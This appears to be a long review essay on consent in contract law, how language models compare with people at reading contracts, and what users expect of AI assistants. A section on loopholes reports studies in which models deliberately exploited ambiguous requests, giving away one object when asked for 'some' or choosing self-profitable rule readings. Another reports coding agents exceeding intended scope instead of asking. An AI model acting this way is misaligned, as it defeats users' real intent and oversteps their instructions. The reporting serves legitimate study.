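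The argument depends on unwritten terms. Few contracts specify what happens if someone breaks them, so the law supplies a remedy, and that remedy affects what the contract is worth. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a homeowner would pay up to $7,500 for a guaranteed deck, but only $7,000 for a promise of either a deck or compensation. She signs at $7,300, believing that a court would make the builder finish. She thinks she has gained $200, but she has agreed to pay $300 more than the promise is worth to her. Because she agreed to a different bargain from the one the law will enforce, her agreement can't justify enforcing the law's version.

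Barnett could reply that people who sign a contract without mentioning remedies accept whatever the law provides, and that the law should match common expectations so that it surprises few people. Seligman answers that silence isn't consent to a rule that contradicts what a person believes, and that beliefs about remedies are too divided for any single rule to match them. Fried accepts that promises leave gaps, which courts must fill using other values, such as fairness. Seligman responds that there is no gap if the homeowner already had a remedy in mind.

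Seligman also argues that taking consent seriously would have unacceptable results. Courts sometimes let a person cancel a contract over a basic mistake if the other side had reason to know of it or if enforcement would be grossly unfair. Laypeople aren't at fault for assuming the law matches ordinary morality, so a great many contracts might be open to cancellation. Commerce couldn't work that way, so he would base contract law for laypeople on values other than consent.

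A good reply is that a belief isn't part of a bargain just because someone holds it. People marry without knowing divorce law, and many would be wrong if asked about it, but we don't usually say that they never agreed to marry. For the mistake to matter as Seligman says, the homeowner must have relied on her belief about remedies when deciding what to pay. If she had never considered the question before taking a survey, she probably didn't rely on it. Many participants readily changed their estimates, which supports this reply.

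It doesn't help with the minority who still expect performance after hearing about damages, and who may well value it too. In a study by Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir, only about one in five Israeli students and businesspeople preferred money to getting what the other side owed them. But Seligman's argument depends most on whether beliefs about remedies change the price people pay, and neither his survey nor the later experiments measured that.

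In *Specific Performance*, Dagan and Heller defend damages by appealing to autonomy. They argue that contract law should respect people's freedom to change course after making a promise, and that paying damages instead of performing preserves this freedom. If they are right, a theory based on autonomy can support the usual remedy even when people are mistaken about it. However, the theory then relies on what a free person should be able to do rather than on what the two parties agreed. Seligman's objection is to theories that rely on the parties' agreement.

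### How much authority lay views have

One argument for following lay views is that people need notice of the law. Hardly anyone consults a lawyer before buying a phone plan, so people can plan around the law only if it resembles what they already believe. A second argument comes mostly from criminal law, where Paul Robinson and John Darley argue that rules lose legitimacy and influence when they depart from people's moral intuitions. A third argument is democratic. Seligman doubts that any acceptance of contract rules by voters through the political process can replace consent when people don't know the rules and would find them contrary to common sense.

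The argument from notice works best where people agree, and often they don't. Laypeople split almost evenly over the meaning of "pollution", and any rule on remedies will surprise many of them. Where they do agree, they may have learned their view from the companies that write the contracts. Tenants who believe that a void clause in their lease is binding need someone to correct them, and a court that adopted their belief would reward the landlord for misleading them.

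The mistaken belief that courts will order people to perform their contracts probably makes people keep more of their promises. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues asked 401 people whether they would break a profitable deal, such as canceling an agreement to sell a car for $11,500 when a neighbor was offering $18,000. People were more willing to cancel after reading that a court might order them to pay $1,500 instead of handing over the car. The mistaken belief may be useful when a contract is too small to be worth a lawsuit, but it can also keep people in deals they would do better to leave.

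Misunderstanding the law on noncompete clauses can discourage employees from leaving for a competitor. J. J. Prescott and Evan Starr found that 70% of employees with unenforceable noncompete clauses were misinformed or uninformed about them. Among employees who received no correction, 51% said the clause would be a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, compared with 26% of those who learned the law.

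The democratic argument is harder to dismiss, but it requires courts to consider all of the public's views. Most participants who read about Kevin's credit card thought he had consented to the hidden fee, but most also wanted to ban such fees. A court that enforced the fee out of respect for public opinion would be ignoring the support for a ban, which a legislature could enact.

Another approach is to treat lay judgments as evidence that a theory has to explain, not as instructions. Tobia points out that legal philosophers rarely regard even a widely shared intuition about an imagined case as final. He discusses an experiment by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde in which a mayor builds a highway, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Participants were more likely to say he harmed it intentionally if animals would die than if the construction would only disturb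 them, though his attitude was the same in both cases. The ordinary idea of intention may depend on how bad the result is, or the bad result may have biased their judgment. Further experiments can help decide between these explanations, and only the first would give a theorist reason to revise an account of intention.

Theorists can read Sommers's findings on consent in the same way. People often think that someone who was lied to still consented. This is a good reason to ask what they mean by "consent", and it may help explain why the law has treated some lies as more serious than others, but it doesn't show that the deceived person has no claim. The danger of this approach is that theorists will accept the intuitions they like and explain away the rest. They can reduce this risk by testing their explanations and holding experts to the same standard. The participants in the highway experiment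 were professional judges, so legal training evidently doesn't remove such effects.

Some scholars would give laypeople's answers much less weight. Felipe Jiménez argues that anyone analyzing a legal concept should look mainly to the judgments of legal officials. The argument is strong for a concept like consent, which has a technical role in law. A judge who holds that a buyer didn't consent has to fit that ruling with earlier cases and give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. Survey respondents don't have to give reasons or apply their answer consistently to the next case.

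Tobia replies that this view also counts against relying on legal philosophers, most of whom aren't officials, and that researchers can run the same experiments on judges. His reply defends experiments more than it defends the authority of laypeople. A better defense of lay evidence is that judges sometimes need it to apply the law. When a rule depends on what consumers reasonably expect or what a word ordinarily means, a judge's own guess about ordinary people may be wrong. The usual rule on remedies depends instead on whether money would adequately compensate the homeowner, so a survey showing that most people expect the builder to finish the deck gives a judge no similar reason to order it.

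## How language models compare with people as readers of contracts

Surveys are expensive, and judges are unreliable at guessing how other people read a clause. Since about 2023, some lawyers and judges have tried asking large language models instead. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next.

Lawyers want language models to predict how ordinary people would read a term, for example whether most phone customers think "unlimited data" promises a speed. They also want the models to reconstruct what the parties agreed on a point their document leaves out, such as who bears the loss if a singer cancels a concert. Researchers can check the predictions by asking ordinary readers, but the reconstructions are harder to check because usually nobody wrote the answer down.

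### Predicting how laypeople read a term

Early results were poor. Waldon and colleagues collected people's answers about 138 insurance claims, then asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available at the time, how many of 100 English speakers would think each claim was covered. Almost every estimate was 80 or 90. The estimates explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, or 33% when the prompt included nine sample scenarios with the real figures. Even with those samples, the model's most frequent estimate was 90 for the man who dropped a candle during a power cut, although only 3% of people thought his storm insurance should pay.

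Arbel and Hoffman nevertheless proposed in 2024 that courts use models as a cheaper alternative to surveys. In Hoffman's later description, a judge would first examine a clause herself, then ask a model for other plausible readings and how likely each is to be the majority's. They also tried a model on the 1975 Iowa burglary case, in which the court made the insurer pay despite the missing tool marks. The model's answer differed from the court's and gave more weight to the policy's wording. Without a survey of policyholders, we can't tell which answer was right about what customers expect.

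Also in 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, put similar questions to chatbots and discussed the answers in two concurring opinions. In *Snell*, a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim about an in-ground trampoline, and Newsom asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In *Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained", because the court had to decide whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text as varied as novels and comment threads. Arbel and Hoffman cite a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though not necessarily to interpret words.

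In *Prompting from the bench*, a later and larger test, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave the same 138 insurance scenarios to GPT-4 and 14 smaller or more openly available models. They worded the question about each scenario in nine ways. Some changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no", while others asked whether the model disagreed with a negative statement. Six models gave the same answer to the plain question in more than 90% of scenarios, regardless of what had happened to the policyholder. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced a consistent answer across all nine wordings.

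That last figure understates how well the best model did, since the researchers concede that one of their questions is complicated even for people. GPT-4 gave consistent answers to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. With the plain question, it predicted the human majority 83% of the time, though the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. One of GPT-4's worst misses involved a sculptor whose bathtub cracks and leaks paint through her floor. It strongly favored coverage under a policy for a "flow of water", but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

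Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found a similar error rate but drew a more favorable conclusion. He collected readings from 4,533 laypeople and 2,373 lawyers on 180 real disputes about contracts, statutes and other legal texts. In each dispute, a judge had called the wording plain. GPT-4 matched the lay majority in 140 disputes (77.8%), and in 83.4% of the disputes where laypeople had a clear majority view. The judges who decided the cases had agreed with the lay majority about as often.

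Whether a model is good enough for a court to use depends on what the court would otherwise rely on. In Martínez's study, GPT-4 correctly predicted the majority view among laypeople 73.7% of the time, significantly more often than either lawyers or laypeople did. Lawyers were better than the models at predicting other lawyers' views, but they overestimated how many of their peers agreed with them in about 70% of cases, compared with about a third for the model. So a model may be a useful check on a judge's false consensus bias when the question is how laypeople read something.

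Memorized court opinions probably don't explain the result, because the models usually couldn't name the case a dispute came from and did about as well when they couldn't as when they could. But Martínez chose only cases in which judges had found the wording plain, so his results are a weaker guide to ambiguous clauses. GPT-4 matched lay readers more often than OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3.

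### Why a model's estimates are not a survey

In 2025 Hoffman asked ChatGPT to simulate what consumers expect. His example was *James B. Nutter & Co. v. Murphy*, a Massachusetts case about reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their homes. The contracts allowed the lender to "invoke the power of sale", and the court had to decide whether this meant a foreclosure power defined by statute. It found the phrase ambiguous but held that a reasonable borrower would expect the lender to be able to foreclose.

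Hoffman gave ChatGPT the facts and told it to simulate 100 versions of the question about consumers' expectations and give a probability distribution for the answer "yes". The probabilities ranged from 77% to 96%. He thinks this roughly reproduces the court's conclusion, and that some judges may like such a "quick and dirty" method.

The chart looks like survey results, but its data come from a language model, not consumers. The range shows how much the model's estimate changed with the wording, not how much borrowers disagree. If the model is wrong about borrowers, all 100 estimates may be wrong in the same direction, and 1,000 more wouldn't help. Surveying more real borrowers, by contrast, would reduce the chance error. Some of the reworded questions also dropped the contract's wording. One asked whether a lender can auction the house of someone who refuses to pay, which tests what people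 know about mortgages rather than how they read "the power of sale".

Asking a model the same question many times doesn't reproduce the disagreement found among people. Martínez prompted a model 100 times on each of his disputes at nine levels of randomness. Even at the highest level, it repeated its usual answer more than 95% of the time, whereas about a quarter of the people in his study typically disagreed with the majority. Asking the model directly what percentage of laypeople would say yes roughly halved the error. Adding examples with real survey figures reduced it further, but that requires surveying people first.

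A model also assigns a probability to each possible next word. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating a 90% probability of "yes" as 90% confidence. The number describes how likely the model is to produce that word, and current models aren't calibrated well enough for it to measure the chance of being right. Researchers have to test whether it tracks the share of people who would agree, and in Purushothama and colleagues' tests the relationship was moderate at best.

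Hoffman accepts that his simulation can't show how real people respond to small changes in a text, or how their experience with a product affects their reading. He suggests that chatbots might instead interview real respondents and adapt the questions as they go.

### Changing the prompt

The law professor Jonathan Choi took five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article and generated 2,000 rewordings of each. He found that language models' judgments depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he used and how he extracted the answer.

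Arbel and Hoffman reply that the model's answer changed less often than this suggests. By their calculation from Choi's figures, GPT-4.1 reversed its answer in at most 3% of the rewordings in two scenarios and 2% to 9% in a third, but in between 28% and 52% in the other two. They point out that all five scenarios come from unusually contested appeals. But a judge is most likely to want help with a contested case, and in such a case a lawyer could keep rewording the question until the model's answer favored her client.

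Their other reply is that people vary too. Choi had also compared models with human judgments about disputed categories, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. According to Arbel and Hoffman, a typical person's rating differed from the average human rating by 21 to 23 points, and GPT-4.1's differed by 19.7. That makes the model about as accurate as one respondent. The average of 100 respondents would typically be off by only about 2 points, because their differences largely cancel out. The comparison therefore supports consulting a model alongside a judge's intuition more than it supports replacing a survey with a model.

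Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They reexamined examples that supporters published, including *Snell*, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often enough to alter who would win. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

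Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that a perfectly consistent method could still measure the wrong thing. Asking thousands of breakfast-cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun might give a stable average, but it would measure only what the buyers believe. Studies like Martínez's partly meet this objection for predictions of how ordinary people read contracts, because they compare the models with real readers. The objection is harder to answer when a court wants the legally correct meaning of a contract. Grimmelmann and colleagues maintain that no experiment can show whether a model gets that right, because there is no accessible answer to check it against.

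Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to Newsom's reason for trusting the models. They argue that a model asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" more likely imitates what people have written about the word's meaning, for instance in dictionaries or online discussions, than analyzes the millions of ordinary sentences about gardens and patios it may have learned from. If so, the judge may get something close to another dictionary definition, without knowing where it came from. Waldon and colleagues advise judges not to rely on asking chatbots directly what legal texts mean.

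### The masking test

Arbel and Hoffman designed their 2026 study partly to answer the claim that there is nothing to check a model's reading of a contract against. In their masking test, they hid a clause of a real contract, asked readers to predict it from the rest, and used the hidden clause as the correct answer.

One of the contracts was between CKS, a bottle manufacturer, and Milo's Tea Company. Milo's agreed to buy all the plastic containers it needed from CKS, and the contract listed prices and estimated yearly volumes. Arbel and Hoffman hid the clause on inventory and invented a dispute. Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes them and stores them for several months, but Milo's then refuses to take them. Readers chose one of four answers:

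- Milo's doesn't have to pay, because the parties didn't agree to use forecasts for planning inventory.
- Milo's doesn't have to pay, because the parties allowed for payment only on signed purchase orders.
- Milo's has to pay, because it gave CKS a projection and CKS relied on it.
- Milo's has to pay, because CKS has held the bottles for a long time.

The hidden clause let CKS bill Milo's for stock it held because of "a purchase order or forecast", so the researchers counted the third answer as correct. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong chose signed purchase orders, which was a sensible guess about how such deals usually work. The fourth answer isn't clearly wrong, because the clause also mentioned stock held for more than three months. The models chose the third answer in 84 of 120 runs, which was better than the lawyers did but no better than laypeople or law students.

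A follow-up question was about what CKS could charge. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. The model did not get this right in any of the 84 successful runs. In 81 of them, it picked the price listed in the part of the contract it could see.

The models did much better on the other two contracts. One was a booking agreement that let an agency keep its commission even if a rapper's show didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The other was a fee agreement that required an injured client to pay his lawyers their full percentage even if he settled without them. The researchers tested 465 laypeople from Prolific, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models from different companies, running each model 20 times.

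Across the three contracts, laypeople found the hidden term 55% of the time, law students did slightly better, and lawyers found it 59% of the time. The differences among these three groups weren't statistically significant. The models found the term 88% of the time, with individual models ranging from 70% to 100%. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. When the researchers also required a correct answer to the follow-up question, people succeeded about 26% of the time and models 54%.

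Some laypeople probably skimmed the contracts, which may account for part of the models' lead. In the booking agreement, only 32% of laypeople found the right answer, although a visible section gave it almost word for word, stating that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". The laypeople were reading whole contracts for about $12 an hour and a chance to win a gift card, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that this was a long and demanding task for an online survey.

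### How much the contract itself told the models

A model might find a hidden clause because it has seen many similar contracts, without learning anything from the one it is given. To test this, the researchers gave the models only each contract's title. They also rewrote the contracts to favor the other side. In a separate study, they hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2025 or 2026.

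| What the models had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| Only the titles of the three contracts | 68% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause followed the usual rule | 93.6% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 59.8% |

Given only the titles, the models scored 43 points above chance, and adding the contract text raised this by another 20. This fits the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the text. How much the text mattered varied by contract. Removing it didn't lower accuracy for the bottle and legal fee contracts, but accuracy for the booking agreement fell almost to chance. When the researchers rewrote the contracts, the models' predictions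 changed with the text, but the researchers thought they changed too little.

The study of 119 contracts makes it unlikely that the results on the first three came from a lucky choice of contracts. Memorization is also unlikely, at least for the two models with published training dates, because both did as well on the 112 contracts that companies filed after the models' training ended as on the full set. But the larger study included no laypeople or lawyers, so the finding that models recover terms better than people rests on three contracts, and on one of those the models only matched laypeople.

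Accuracy was highest for standardized documents, at 98% for promissory notes and 95% for credit facilities. It was 76% for employment agreements and 61% for indemnification provisions, where one side promises to cover the other's losses. All six models failed on the same five contracts, including a license that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, they all chose the same wrong answer. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

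Arbel and Hoffman write that even on unusual deals, at about 60%, the models beat every group of people they tested. That isn't a fair comparison. The lawyers' 59% came from the three original contracts, and nobody knows how they would have done on the unusual clauses among the 119. (A model, not a panel of lawyers, also decided which clauses were unusual, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.)

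### What a hidden clause can and cannot settle

The masking test shows that researchers can sometimes grade a model's reading of a contract, despite the objection that they never can. When researchers remove a clause that the parties wrote, that clause is the correct answer, and the models identified it far more often than chance would predict. The results also give some support to the idea that the rest of a document contains useful evidence about a missing term.

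Interpreting a disputed word is a different task from predicting which clauses a contract contains. When an insurer and a policyholder disagree about whether bacteria in sand are "pollution", both can see all the words, and the question is how to apply them. A model that is excellent at predicting that a policy contains a pollution exclusion might be no better than anyone else at deciding what the exclusion covers.

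Real gaps may also differ from artificial ones. Parties sometimes leave a point out because they tried to agree on it and failed, so there is no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman exclude these cases from their claim. In other cases, nobody thought of the problem. The researchers are unsure whether such unwritten terms would be easier or harder to predict than written ones. The gaps would be easier to fill if parties omit what seems obvious, but those that lead to lawsuits may involve events nobody foresaw.

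A further difficulty with standard-form contracts is that a model may predict what the company wrote without showing what the customer expected. If page nine of the phone contract were missing, a model familiar with many phone contracts might correctly predict that the page let the company slow the connection after 2 gigabytes. That wouldn't show that the customer expected a slowdown when she bought "unlimited data". Arbel and Hoffman admit that it is odd to ask what the parties would have bargained for when nobody bargained. They still think that a model's prediction is not obviously worse than the hunches and surveys courts would otherwise use to find consumers' reasonable expectations, and that it is cheaper for a customer to challenge.

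They propose that a party submit a model's prediction as evidence, not that models replace judges. The party would disclose the model, version, prompt and settings so that the other side could run its own test. To stop lawyers from shopping for a favorable model after a dispute begins, the parties could name one in the contract with a "choice of model" clause. Two companies with lawyers could negotiate that clause, but in a consumer contract the company would choose the model, and few customers would read the clause.

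## What people may expect of an AI system that carries out their instructions

The contract studies asked people about leases, insurance policies and used cars, not AI systems, so their results apply only by analogy to people who give instructions to an AI assistant. There is little direct evidence, and most of it measures something slightly different from what people expect when an AI assistant carries out their instructions.

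Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that can manage her accounts, "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use." She hasn't opened her streaming service since spring. She has stopped going to the gym but plans to start again in January. She never opens her cloud storage app, which backs up her photos every night. The assistant can safely cancel the streaming service, but whether it should cancel the other two depends on what she means by "use". In legal terms, she is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

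### How well the contract findings carry over

False consensus bias is probably the finding that applies best to instructions given to an AI system. Readers of insurance clauses overestimated the share of people who agreed with their reading by 15 percentage points or more on average. If the woman assumes that anyone would count the photo backup as something she uses, she has no reason to mention it.

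Those readers were interpreting someone else's words, though, while she chose her own and knows what she meant. Two related biases fit her position better. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a review, describes the illusion of transparency, in which speakers overestimate how visible their intentions are and so tell listeners less than they need to know. The other is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of reasoning like someone who doesn't know what you know. She knows what the storage app does at night, but the assistant may have only a record that she never opens it.

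People also seem to expect too much of the instructions they write. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how it would behave. Their predictions correlated with its behavior on all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyze, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. This optimism about the result differs somewhat from overrating one's clarity, since a person can know that an instruction is vague and still expect it to work. Either mistake would discourage her from explaining further.

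Sometimes the woman may have no further intention to explain. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that people often know intuitively what they want but struggle to put it into words. It gives the example of someone who asks how to be more productive without realizing that the problem is burnout. The woman may likewise not have decided whether she is going back to the gym.

A court interpreting a standard form often looks for the meaning ordinary customers would give it, but the assistant needs to know what this one person meant. Suppose 70% of people would say that she uses the photo backup and 30% would say she doesn't (invented numbers). An assistant that always predicted the majority's reading would misunderstand three users in ten. So GPT-4's fairly good record at predicting how most laypeople read a contract is only partly reassuring here.

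The preference for wording over purpose applies less well to instructions given to an AI assistant. People showed it when judging whether somebody had broken a public rule, and showed it more strongly when they had to match a stranger's answer. A contract also binds two sides, and each may want to hold the other to the text, whereas the woman's instruction binds only the assistant and she can change it whenever she likes. The subjective theory, on which words mean what their author had in mind, therefore suits her instruction better than it suits a contract over which a buyer and seller disagree.

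A user may still want some instructions followed to the letter. "Spend no more than $50" is useful mainly because she can predict how the assistant will apply it. A company that writes one set of instructions for an assistant serving thousands of customers is more like a restaurant owner who bans dogs, because customers may rely on the wording and the company can't explain itself to each of them.

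Deference to fine print is the weakest part of the analogy, because the tenants with the leaking roof felt bound by words their landlord had written, while the woman chose her own words and wants the assistant to act on them. She might blame herself for phrasing the request badly, much as people blamed Kevin for not reading his credit card contract.

An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers swapped the roles of a human and an AI system. In one version, the AI tells the human to generate money, and the human independently decides to hack banks. When the instruction was this open-ended, participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, human or AI. But people might divide the blame differently for a blunder like canceling a photo backup than for a crime like hacking a bank.

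The fine-print findings apply directly to the terms the woman accepted when she signed up for the assistant. She is an ordinary customer with a standard-form contract, so if it disclaims liability for the assistant's mistakes, she may never complain.

### Obeying the words and missing the point

Psychologists have studied how people use loopholes, deliberately following the words of a request but not its point. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, give the example of a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor. The girl piles her toys on the bed. In their survey, 260 parents reported that 60% of their 425 children used or had used loopholes, typically starting at age 5 or 6.

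The researchers then asked 55 adults to judge stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole. The adults expected the child to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing, by about 0.65 points on a four-point scale, and expected the parent to be more amused by the loophole. In a small pilot with 20 children, one child explained that the girl in such a story "is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

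Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, repeated the test with 360 American adults and stories about grown-ups. In one story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce his basketball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected loopholes like this to bring 1.1 points less trouble than refusal but 4.3 points more than doing as asked. They therefore expected a loophole to bring about four-fifths of the extra trouble that refusal would.

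Half of the participants read stories about moral wrongs instead. In one, Finn takes a package from a neighbor's porch, a friend tells him to put it back, and he returns it and steals a different one. In these stories, loopholes led to roughly as much trouble as refusal, and the 0.25-point gap could easily be chance. A second study, in which 150 people compared loopholes and refusals directly, confirmed that loopholes lose much of their advantage in moral cases, but it did not find that people think loopholes are worse than refusal. Finn's second theft would be wrong even if nobody had asked him anything, so these ratings partly measure disapproval of stealing.

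If people judge AI systems as they judge Omar, they will give an assistant that cancels the photo backup little credit for following the word "use" literally. But Omar knew what his housemate wanted, while an assistant may have misunderstood, and people usually forgive an honest mistake more readily than a trick. Participants in these studies judged only people, so the studies give no direct evidence of how users would react to a mistake or a trick by an AI system.

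Researchers have also tested whether language models use loopholes themselves. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, the model always answered correctly, so it had not simply failed to understand the request.

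Other models behaved differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave away more than one object, but in a card game with an ambiguous rule, it picked the profitable reading more often than any other model. The researchers paired every version of the game with one that reversed the payoffs, so a model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 out of 100 on average. Claude scored above 50 but far below what a perfect loophole user would score. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may act differently.

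Choi and colleagues also gave the models 36 stories that Bridgers and others had written for people. In one, somebody asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper", and the loophole is to add a single sheet. According to earlier research they cite, people's willingness to use a loophole depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. The models showed no such consistent pattern.

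In the experiment with the rings, the researchers had given the model a goal that conflicted with the user's. Conflicting goals seem to encourage people to use loopholes too, and in *Learning Loopholes* children predicted that other children would use them more when goals conflicted. A model with such a goal is more like the other party to a contract than the woman's own assistant. She would be dealing with such a model if she asked the streaming company's chatbot to cancel her subscription and the company had told it to keep as many subscribers as possible.

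### Acting, guessing or asking

An assistant that isn't sure what a user means can follow the words, infer the user's aim or ask. Users differ in how much initiative they want it to take. In the usability study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some saw AI agents as "thought partners" and others as tools for carrying out a task. One participant listed questions about hotels that an agent couldn't answer alone, such as whether to book one bed or two. In *Morae* (2025), blind and low-vision participants expected agents to make websites and apps much easier to use, but agents' automatic choices often didn't match their preferences.

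*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that manage software systems and found that they tended to act on incomplete instructions rather than ask, almost regardless of how much damage a mistake could do. They handled vaguely worded aims well when only one target was possible. Most errors came from instructions that didn't name the target. On shared systems, such as those that direct network traffic, agents went beyond the intended scope in 60% to 77% of cases. An everyday instruction like "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use" also leaves the target unclear, because it doesn't specify which subscriptions to cancel.

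More recent models ask more often, but still not very often. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Only 24% of all the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user had requested a review first, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. The woman could therefore get more questions by adding "check with me first", but only if she realizes that her request is unclear.

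Asking users questions also has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. An AI assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations. One met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant who needed a smart lock installed within a week might get a plan that takes two weeks.

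| | Assistant asked first | Assistant didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 55.0 seconds | 80.7 seconds |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |

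The assistant's questions made people more willing to accept both correct and flawed recommendations. The gap in acceptance rates between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so people became no better at telling them apart. Those who answered questions also accepted 60% of flaws in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% elsewhere. The questions did have a benefit, since participants who answered them later requested changes to suit their tastes for 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group.

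The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a plan that fits the answers. Participants also sent a request that the researchers had written, so the experiment couldn't test whether people overrate the clarity of their own words. Zheng and colleagues compared an assistant that asked questions with one that didn't, so their results don't show whether users would prefer an assistant that follows their wording to one that infers their aim.

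### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to obey users and developers except in certain cases, such as some harmful requests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that models should "pursue autonomously". An assistant that looks past a user's words should therefore try to identify the user's purpose, not substitute a better one. Even an assistant that has a duty to obey an instruction still has to work out what the instruction means.

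Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a similar document for Claude models. When announcing it, Anthropic said it wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", because people who write rules can't foresee every situation. The document keeps a few fixed rules for especially dangerous behavior, where predictability matters more. Hart and Fuller argued over much the same trade-off. But Anthropic was explaining its own rules for Claude, and a user who asks for a cancellation may want more literal obedience than the company does.

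### How to test the analogy

An experiment could test the analogy between contracts and instructions to an AI system by describing the same request and the same mistake in different settings. Participants would read that a woman pays for help with her accounts and asks for "the subscriptions I don't use" to be cancelled. One group would see this as a term in a signed contract with a company, another as a request to a human assistant, and a third as a request to an AI system. In every version, she loses her photo backup as a result. Participants would say whether the helper did what she asked, whether it should have checked first, and who is to blame.

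A second set of stories would reverse the mismatch. The helper keeps the gym membership, which she plainly doesn't use, after guessing correctly that she wants to go back. If people favor wording mainly in documents that bind two sides, they should defend canceling the backup more, and keeping the gym membership less, in the contract version than in the other two. A difference between the human and AI versions would suggest that people expect machines in particular to take instructions literally, or to be unusually good at guessing what someone wants.

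The design has six groups. The test of whether the framing changes the preference for wording compares two differences between groups, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points even with 200 people in each group. Detecting a small effect would require a much larger sample.

Stories like these would still measure how people judge somebody else's instruction. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a task that could show how people judge their own. Participants see a picture and describe it for an AI system that will try to recreate it. The system asks up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants can stop answering whenever they like. Researchers could also ask participants, before the first question, how closely they expect the result to match the original. They could then compare that estimate with how closely a picture generated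 from the description alone matches the original, which would show how much people overrate their own instructions.
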